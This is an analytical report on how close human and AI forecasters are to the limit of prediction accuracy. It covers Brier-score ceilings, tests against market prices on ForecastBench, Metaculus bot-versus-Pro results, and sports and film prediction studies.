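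Several verdicts on each case also allow a direct estimate of the lowest possible error rate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that if each case's chance c of a "yes" is known exactly, this rate can be estimated without building a model, by averaging the smaller of c and 1 − c over the cases. In practice, c is estimated from the verdicts of a handful of people. If three readers each toss a coin, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the formula then gives an error rate of zero. Averaged over all their possible verdicts, it gives 25% when the true figure is 50%, so having too few readers makes the ceiling look too high.

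Estimates can also put the ceiling too low. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) found that one published method estimated the lowest possible error rate for an image task to be higher than the rate an existing model had already achieved. A score beyond the estimated limit can mean that the estimate is wrong or that the model trained on the test's answers. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) found that common estimators underestimate the ceiling in studies that predict brain recordings, which makes the remaining room look smaller than it is.

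Noise in the information a forecaster receives also lowers the ceiling, but repeated measurement can recover part of the loss. Suppose a blood test is used to tell sick people from healthy ones. The two groups are equally common, their average true levels are two within-group standard deviations apart, and measurement error accounts for half the variation within each group in a single reading. The best possible accuracy is then 76% with one reading, 79% with the average of two and 81% with the average of four. More readings cannot raise it above 84%, a limit set by how much the true blood level reveals about the disease. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) derives a curve that flattens in this way and suggests using it as a test. If measurement error is limiting a prediction, repeated readings should improve it along the curve.

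### Beating the baseline

Researchers can't rerun most real events, so they have to look for a method that does better than the baseline. If a method beats the baseline on new questions with the same information, the baseline had at least that much room for improvement. In the trading experiment by Dana and colleagues, for example, combining market prices with stated beliefs showed that the price alone left room for an improvement of about 0.0085 on those questions, subject to sampling error.

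Sometimes correcting the prices themselves is enough. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political questions on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket were often too close to 50%, and that the size of the error varied with the subject and the time left before the outcome. The usual risk is fitting the correction too closely to past data. The study's formula explained 87.3% of the differences in calibration between groups of Kalshi trades, but only 71.5% when used to predict each group from the others.

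Failing to beat the baseline is much weaker evidence, since every method tried so far may have missed the same thing. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the forecasting limit by analogy with chess and other fields. These estimates are weaker still, and he concedes that they are not convincing.

Luck is the most common cause of false alarms. As the first section showed, a gap of 0.01 can take about 250 questions to detect, and a researcher who tries twenty useless variants on the same questions will probably find one that seems to work. Testing that variant once on new questions usually shows whether it does.

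Leaked answers are harder to spot. Developers often test AI forecasters on past questions, because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months, but the answers to past questions are already online. In the worked case from the first section, the crowd scores 0.17 and a perfect forecast scores 0.16. A system that copies the crowd but finds the answers to 5% of the questions would score 0.1615. It would appear to have captured 85% of the room for improvement, and with 6% of the answers it would score better than the perfect forecast.

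To keep later information from leaking into its forecasts, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives every question its own cut-off date and blocks its search tools from returning any later document. A model may still have learned the answer in training, so the questions also need to resolve after the training data ends. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not accept claims of matching superforecasters that rest on already-resolved questions, partly because many of the studies report leaks. One sign of a leak is that a model's lead shrinks sharply on questions whose answers nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

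### Why a calibrated price proves little

Market prices alone don't show where the ceiling is, even if they are calibrated. A calibrated market's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which looks like the formula for irreducible uncertainty, but p here is the market's price, not the best possible forecast. The following example compares three forecasters on 900 events, 270 of which happen.

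| Forecasts | Average of p(1 − p) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on all 900 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% on 600 and 70% on 300 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0% on 400, 30% on 300 and 90% on 200 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the average of p(1 − p) equals each one's own score. Treating that average as the ceiling would imply that none of them could improve, even the first, who knows only the base rate. Good calibration means a trader cannot gain just by relabelling prices, but better information or better use of it could still improve the forecasts.

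### Testing a price history

Calibration compares each price with the outcome but doesn't measure how the price moves over time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in price. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the price, so it is 0.25 at a price of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

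The proof takes one line of algebra. If the price goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster's next belief equals the current one on average, because anyone who expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The average of p − q is therefore zero for any given p, and so is the right-hand side.

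The coin game from the previous section illustrates the rule. Before two tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.1875. After a head, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. After a tail, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

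To test a market, a researcher collects many price histories, adds up all the movement and divides it by the total reduction in uncertainty. Rational prices would give a ratio of 1 on average, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. One history is weak evidence unless its price swings widely. A contract that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25, but under the paper's proven bound its movement would have to exceed about 2 for a test on that history alone to reject rational updating. The paper's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3 across the data, which takes about a dozen resolved contracts that start at 50%.

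They applied the test to three sources. Forecasts of world events by some 3,400 volunteers had a ratio of 1.20. A website's algorithm for predicting baseball games had a ratio of 0.93, so its forecasts moved too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, from more than 7 million observations, had a ratio of 1.046, which fell to 1.012 when the researchers removed very small trades. Random jitter from trading moves prices without adding information, so the higher ratio is probably partly noise.

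An average near 1 can also hide errors that cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, looked at over 5 million sports-betting transactions and at options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Their laboratory experiment showed a matching pattern, with people treating very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were and underestimating strong ones.

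If prices fail the test by more than chance and trading noise can explain, there is some room for improvement, because the prices left out information in their own history. A forecaster can be calibrated and still fail. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an algorithm that uses only the current score of a baseball game. If a team that leads 2–0 always wins, the algorithm correctly puts its chance of winning at 100%, but may lower it to 75% when the score becomes 2–1, because it doesn't take the earlier lead into account. The test does not measure how much better a forecast could be.

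Passing proves even less about the ceiling. In the coin game, a forecaster who ignores the first toss says 25% until the result is known. A quarter of the time the forecast jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.5625, and otherwise it falls to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. The average movement is again 0.1875, so the forecaster passes. The forecaster's Brier score is also 0.1875, and using the first toss would have lowered it to 0.125.

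## Testing whether a forecaster adds anything to a market price

A more direct test than studying a price's history is to check whether the price and another forecaster's probabilities together predict better than the price alone. ForecastBench has the data for this. About every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems a new set of questions, shows them market prices for half of the questions, and later publishes the forecasts.

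### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and data series such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia figures. The other half are market questions from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Manifold and Polymarket are actual markets, while the other two publish crowd forecasts, which the benchmark treats as prices.

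The organisers record each market question's price ten days before forecasts are due and show it to forecasters with the question, but the scoring uses the price on the due date. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked this out from the benchmark's public code and data.

Because each round has different questions, the main leaderboard adjusts market scores for difficulty by subtracting the price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the due-date price is 70%, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens. The price scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the price, and a forecaster who always repeated the due-date price would score zero. The benchmark calculates the published index by adding back the price's average score over all questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and applying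 the square-root formula from the first section.

The human scores come from a single round of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their median forecast scored 0.0830 on those questions, and the market price on the due date scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The overall score is the simple average of the market and dataset scores, so these 57 questions count as much as the 521 resolved dataset questions.

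### Parity and the objections to it

In July 2026, tests could not rule out that several AI systems were as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. AI systems had already caught up in May on dataset questions, where it helps to look up many figures and work out base rates.

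The institute warns that many confidence intervals overlap and that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve. It considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, objected that the people in the comparison had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. The objection has some force, since teamwork improved scores considerably in the Good Judgment Project. The comparison uses the median forecast for each question, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of superforecasters per question at about eight. A median cancels some individual errors, but it can't add what people would have learned from discussion or later news.

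Good Judgment also complained about the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can largely be answered from climate records. Good Judgment's point that Metaculus's Pro forecasters lead the bots by a large margin is out of date, because Wilson found almost no gap in the summer contest.

Another problem is the number of AI entries. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster warns that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

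The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On 19 November, Alexander still cited the July post for ForecastBench's result, so the human forecasts in the comparison probably still date from 2024.

New human forecasts would make the test of parity fairer, but matching superforecasters is different from beating the price. Dominus reports a 95% confidence interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' adjusted market score. A system that beat the price by 0.002 and one that beat it by 0.03 would both fall inside that range. A test of parity on market questions might not distinguish either system from the superforecasters, even though the first would be almost useless to someone who already had the price and the second would be very valuable.

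Studies that leave out the price are even less informative on this point. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. The study didn't compare the models' forecasts with Polymarket's prices, so it can't show whether the forecasts contained information that the prices didn't.

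### The copier's score

Dominus proposes drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score of a forecaster who resubmits the price in the prompt. That score depends a good deal on the date of the price. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the price from ten days earlier had 0.0843. Ten days of news and trading account for the difference of 0.0076, which is about three quarters of the room in the first section's worked case.

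| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same kind of runs, without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the baseline that copies the price from the prompt. The last two rows are medians for language models that the benchmark's organisers ran on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price improved the median by about 16 points, but the models would have gained almost three more by repeating the price unchanged.

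Dominus then ran a bootstrap significance test on each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test redraws an entry's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average score could vary by luck. If an entry is only as good as the price, it has about a 2.5% chance of appearing better. Of the 527 entries, 437 were clearly worse than the price. The other 90 might be equal to it, and luck alone would make about two of those appear better. Two did: Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

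Dominus also corrected for running so many tests, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 of the 527 entries were still significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better.

Both figures need qualifying. The test compared the 442 with the due-date price, which was not in the prompts, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price "they were handed". An entry that exactly copied the price in its prompt could therefore be among the 442. The due-date price is a fair standard for systems that can search the web, since they could have looked it up.

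The test found no entry that beat the price, but it could not have detected a lone winner among the 527 entries. Such a winner would have needed a p-value below 0.0001, and the smallest possible with 2,000 redraws is 0.0005. More redraws would probably not have changed the result for Cassi or the superforecasters, whose p-values were well above that threshold.

Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the table, probably on many of the same questions. Picking the best of many entries therefore still lowers its p-value.

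The index is also a poor measure of progress over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. It fell because the average score that the benchmark adds back to everyone's rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 hardly changed, so it is the better number to quote.

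### What a forecast adds to the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still improve it. Suppose half the events in a group happen. Traders have a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, so prices are either 70% or 30%. A forecaster has a separate clue that is right 60% of the time, and forecasts 60% or 40%. If both clues point to yes, multiplying the odds gives 78%. If the traders' clue points to yes and the forecaster's to no, it gives 61%.

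| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Brier score combined with the price | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Has a separate, weaker clue | 0.240 | 0.203 | 0.017 nats |

The copier would rank higher on a leaderboard despite adding nothing to the price. The last column shows the gain in log-likelihood. To measure it, a researcher fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the forecast. The gain is the difference between their average log scores, expressed in nats because the scores use natural logarithms. For events priced at 50%, a forecaster who can separate those with a 60% chance from those with a 40% chance adds 0.02 nats. Separating 71% from 29% adds 0.09 nats, and separating 52% from 48% adds about 0.001.

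*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) applied this measure to ForecastBench. According to the preprint, subtracting the price's score from each forecaster's is not enough, because on a shared set of questions it changes every score by the same amount. This shows who beat the price but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. The best of them, a run of OpenAI's GPT-4o that scored 0.100, had the price in its prompt and added nothing to it.

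Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with about 371,000 forecasts, the models added an average of about 0.001 nats per forecast. Newer models added no more than older ones. The uncorrected average was 0.0046, but part of that came from overfitting. Adding a second variable to a formula always improves its fit to the data it is fitted to, even if the variable is pure noise, by about 1/(2N) nats for N questions. With 50 questions that is 0.01 nats, ten times the corrected average, so the researchers subtracted this correction in each round. They also fitted the formulas on half of one round's questions and tested them on the other half, and again found a gain close to zero.

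Superforecasters did far better on the same measure. The 23 who answered at least 20 market questions in the July 2024 round added 0.091 nats on average after the correction. On the 56 market questions that the superforecasters answered, they were ahead of the models by 0.087 nats.

The model figure is better supported than the human one. Vaticinus Research's human figure depends on one round, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.087 runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be very small. Superforecasters answered only about 28 questions each on average, which is too few for the split-half check, and the 1/(2N) correction is least reliable in small samples. The group is also little known, its preprint names no individual authors, and it builds forecasting systems, so it has an interest in how rival models look.

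The date of the price may also favour the humans. The preprint reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the price on the 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. The preprint probably used the older price from the prompts, which would explain at least part of the difference. If so, some of the superforecasters' apparent advantage over the price came from ten days of news that most of the models could not look up. The older price can't explain all of that advantage, since the superforecasters also beat the due-date price in Dominus's analysis.

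The models' average of 0.001 nats comes from configurations that the benchmark's organisers ran with fairly simple prompts. Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004 nats. That lead disappeared when the researchers dropped the best single round, so they treat it only as a hint that research adds more than a bigger model does.

### Systems that do their own research

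The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, is the strongest evidence for that hint. Ten copies of a language model separately search the news and make forecasts, then a supervising model looks up the points they disagree on. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, as described in the second section.

The researchers tested the system on 322 heavily traded prediction markets at five dates in each market's life, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). An average with two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the system scored 0.106, so adding the system improved on the price alone even though the system was less accurate than the price.

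The gain of about 0.005 is roughly equivalent to 0.009 nats or more. That is several times the average for plain models in the Vaticinus preprint, though on different questions. It is also about the smallest gain this test could detect. By the first section's arithmetic, the average gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 370 independent questions. The test covered 322 markets, and the five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so they are not five independent questions. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero, but it is too narrow if the calculation treated the five dates as separate questions.

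The markets had already closed, so the search results could also have leaked answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a deliberately harsh check on ForecastBench questions, they replaced the forecast with 50% wherever several results looked suspicious, which worsened the average score by only 0.0007. Leaks would have to be much more common in the 322 markets to account for a gain of 0.005.

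They also ran the system on open markets, where no answer could leak. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to show which was more accurate. Without web search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always forecasting 50%.

To find where models do best against the market price, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 markets from the Kalshi exchange at five points in each market's life, without seeing the price. None beat the price overall, but seven did when the price was between 40% and 60%. On those forecasts, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 30% better than the market's. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, its score was 69% worse than the market's.

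Part of this contrast is arithmetic. A forecast that is 15 points off adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score at any price. That is 9% of a calibrated market's score when the price is 50%, but 47% when it is 95%. This helps explain why the losses at extreme prices look so large, but not why models beat the market near 50%.

Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench, where the average entry did best relative to the price when the price was near 50%. Half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a forecaster has little room to improve on the price. An average over all questions can therefore hide most of an advantage that exists only on uncertain ones.

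The models' training data may partly explain the *TimeSeek* result. Four of the ten models beat the price just after a market opened, and none did just before it closed. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. But half the markets ran for 89 days or more, so many must have opened before October. A model trained on news up to October could know things that traders in August did not. This would fit with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beating the opening prices without any web search. A simpler explanation also fits: few people trade in new markets, so their prices are poor. The study gives no confidence intervals, and only 129 of its 750 market snapshots had prices between 40% and 60%.

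### Interest rates and elections

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result, the AI system only matched the market, and the system's explanation for April 2026 included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

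The test was also small, with only about fourteen decisions to score, because the Federal Reserve decides on rates about every six weeks. Markets are usually close to the right answer by the time of each decision. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely matched the Federal Reserve's decision every time, including the unusually large cut of September 2024, which had divided other forecasters.

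Good Judgment says that superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score for that decision was 0.0064, so a perfect forecast could have improved on it by only that much. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market* cites an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. A 30% reduction in a Brier score of 0.0064 would be a gain of about 0.002.

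Good Judgment's own test on the US Senate elections of November 2026 has a similar weakness. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four did. But races on the same day tend to swing together, so one correct view of the national mood could have produced most of the superforecasters' lead.

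### A checklist for testing a forecaster against a price

- Fix the price's time stamp. Record the price when the candidate's forecast becomes final, and use that same price for every comparison. An older price gives the candidate credit for news that traders have since taken into account, while a newer one penalises it for news it could not have seen. In ForecastBench, ten days changed the price's score by more than the AIA Forecaster's whole gain.
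- Hide the answers. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are safest. If a test has to use past questions, the price itself should date from after the end of the model's training data, as well as the outcome.
- Correct for many tests. Name the candidate before any of the questions resolve, or count every version tried. Treat several forecasts on one market as one piece of evidence, and do the same for events that tend to go the same way.
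- Report the copier's score on the same questions, next to the candidate's. Then report the score of the price and the candidate combined, with the weights set on earlier questions. Compare that with a corrected price as well as the raw one, because mixing in any forecast can improve prices that are consistently too extreme or too cautious, even if the forecast contains no information about the events.

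## World events: how near the best forecasters are to the limit

A test against a market price shows whether a forecaster knows something the traders missed, but not how far the best forecasters are from the limit. The closest evidence on that comes from Metaculus, which gives its strongest human forecasters and the best AI bots the same questions about world events.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

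*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season. From January to April, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus picked largely at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. Metaculus hid those forecasts and comments from the bots, which had to answer in the last hour and a half before the question closed.

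On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. ForecastBench's result for Cassi AI's system lacks that protection against selection by luck.

The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots gave 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score −15.4. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into the bots' typical probability for an outcome to which the Pros gave 70%.

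| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 70% |

The summer interval is a rough one, worked back from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

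Almost all of the gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026, a period in which Metaculus ran no Pro comparison. In Q2 2025, a simple bot that gave one standard prompt to OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173. The leading bot makers who answered a survey had moved to newer models and mostly built systems that do more research before forecasting.

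Despite the tie, either team could be ahead by a useful margin, because the contest had too few questions to detect one reliably. In the first section's worked example, the crowd is ten percentage points off, and a perfect forecaster would beat it by only 2.6 points on this scale. If results varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, a 2.6-point lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 questions, twice as many as the Pros answered.

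Individual Pros did better than the bots, though their lead shrank. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, but only four did in summer, when bots took four of the top ten places.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a tournament of about fifty questions a season, open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that in early July forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, but he describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

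Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th.

Rankings also depend on diligence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that the site's simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd in the spring Cup, both against all 1,130 people and against the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who finished above it had therefore answered that many, which would take a person many evenings, though a bot can do it with almost no effort.

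### What a tie with the best people can mean

Improving bots will catch up with the Pros, then stall if the ceiling is just above the Pros or keep going if it is far above. Either way, the score will be near zero around the time they catch up, so the recent ties are equally consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that people are near the limit and Alexander's expectation that AI will pass them.

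The change from spring to summer does not distinguish the two cases either. Metaculus found that the best general-purpose models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, on a scale roughly comparable to the contest's, which would add 3.6 points over four months. The bot team gained 0.99 points, with a standard error of about 3.6, so the data fit both no improvement and improvement at the earlier rate.

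Another year of results should be more informative. If the old trend continues, the bots will lead by about ten points in summer 2027, which a contest of 100 questions would probably detect. A gap still within two or three points of zero would suggest that the ceiling is near. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and settled within two.

Even a lasting tie between the bots and the Pros would be hard to interpret, because the human side is changing too. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. If the Pros adopt whatever the bots do well, the gap could stay near zero for years while both improve.

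One remedy is to score both teams against a fixed standard, such as always saying 50%, though that score depends on the questions as well as on skill. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* explains that, on Metaculus's version of the score, a perfect forecaster expects 0 on a question with a true chance of 50% and 100 on one whose outcome is certain. A season of harder questions would therefore look like a decline in skill. A group of Pros who agree to work without AI would be a cleaner comparison.

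### Sports and films: the case for little room

Reeves's doubts go back to *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which tested how much better markets predict than simpler methods. It covered 7,152 American football games, 19,633 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

A simple football model starts with the usual chance that a home team wins, which is 58%. It then subtracts the visitors' share of wins in their last 16 games from the home team's share, and adds half the difference. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance of winning.

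The researchers compared methods on three measures. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. Calibration error is the typical distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Discrimination is how well a method separates likely wins from unlikely ones. If home teams win 58% of the time, someone who gives every home team a 58% chance is well calibrated but has a discrimination of zero.

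| Method | Error in predicted winning margin (game points) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas betting market | 13.3 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Average of entrants in a prediction contest | 13.4 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Three-number model | 13.7 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The market was 3% more accurate than the model and 1% more accurate than the contest entrants. Goel and colleagues also tried to improve on the market with a formula that combined its prediction with which two teams were playing. The formula's error on games held back for testing was still 13.3.

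The 3% gap is substantial when expressed in Brier scores. The calibration and discrimination figures imply scores of about 0.215 for the market and 0.224 for the model. The 0.009 difference is almost as large as the entire room for improvement in the first section's worked case. The study's figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat smaller or larger.

In baseball, the market and a similar model had the same error to two decimal places. The simple model did best on films, where it predicted takings from the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 2.0, against 1.9 for the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market. Predicting the average takings for every film was off by a factor of nearly 7.

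Cinemas decide how many screens to give a film partly by guessing how many people will come, so the film model already contains a good deal of combined human judgment. This makes it a less simple alternative to the market than it looks, and its results are weaker evidence than they seem that two or three facts hold nearly all the predictive power.

A tie between a market and a model also doesn't show how accurate forecasts could get, because both could be missing the same things. Goel and colleagues say only that their results suggest there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

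Reeves made a bolder argument in AGI Friday in July 2026. He thinks most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, so small unmeasured differences grow until they overwhelm the forecast. In a game between two good teams, he says, not even a superintelligence could do much better than giving the favourite about 60%. He expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, but compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. In a footnote he limits the claim to the next couple of years and allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

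### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that sports are arranged to be uncertain. Leagues cap salaries and let weak teams pick new players first, because people wouldn't watch a contest with a known winner. Given this, he argues, the market's gain is large. Knowing how good the two teams are cut the football error by 0.8, and moving from the model to the market cut it by another 0.4, or half as much. He calls these percentage points, but the table above shows they are points on the scoreboard.

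Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by repeating the football analysis on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the total. The error from knowing only the home advantage rose to 15.1. The model's error was 13.5, against 13.2 for the Las Vegas market and 13.0 for TradeSports, a smaller betting exchange. The markets' lead over the model was still only 2% to 4%. The market's lead was 6% for films, which are not arranged to be uncertain either.

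Alexander's stronger point compares how much experts improve on guessing in each field. Always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. The football market's error of 0.46 on the chance of a home win corresponds to a Brier score of 0.21, an improvement of 0.04. On Metaculus, he puts the Pros' improvement over guessing at 0.13. World events are therefore much more predictable than football, and limits measured in football do not apply to them.

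That is true, but a wide spread measures the improvement forecasters have already made and is a poor measure of what remains. If a tournament added a hundred questions as easy as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, the spread would widen, but the room for improvement would hardly change, since everyone already gives nearly the right answer. Some of the 0.13 also takes little skill to get. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved as "no", so a forecaster who said 33% every time would have beaten the constant 50% by about 0.03.

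Alexander's example at the other extreme is the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might already be able to answer it with near certainty. If so, today's expert forecasts could be very far from the ceiling.

### Three analogies for the ceiling

Alexander then estimates the ceiling by analogy. His scale follows Metaculus, which sets GPT-4o at zero and measures skill by differences in log scores. He puts a forecaster who always says 50% at −20, the Pros at about 35 and a perfect record at 100. Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, gets 40 to 50. Each "anchor" assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance gained.

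| Earlier advance | Limit for AI |
|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market, as in the 2010 study | 56 |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 |
| From the best human chess players towards perfect play, taken as three pawns | 85 |

The results depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from the team's own record page, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic. A score of 50 puts Samotsvety 15 points above the Pros, and Alexander adds another 15 to get his limit of 65. A score of 40 reduces the lead to 5 points and the limit to 45. For the chess anchor, he adds three times the lead to Samotsvety's score, which gives 95 if the team scores 50 and 55 if it scores 40. His own figure of 85 lies between them. The ten-point uncertainty in Samotsvety's score therefore changes the estimated limit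 by 20 points with the first method and 40 with the chess anchor.

The estimate in the first section comes from these limits. If a market prices an event at 50% and the event is going to happen, an AI at the limit would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the anchor.

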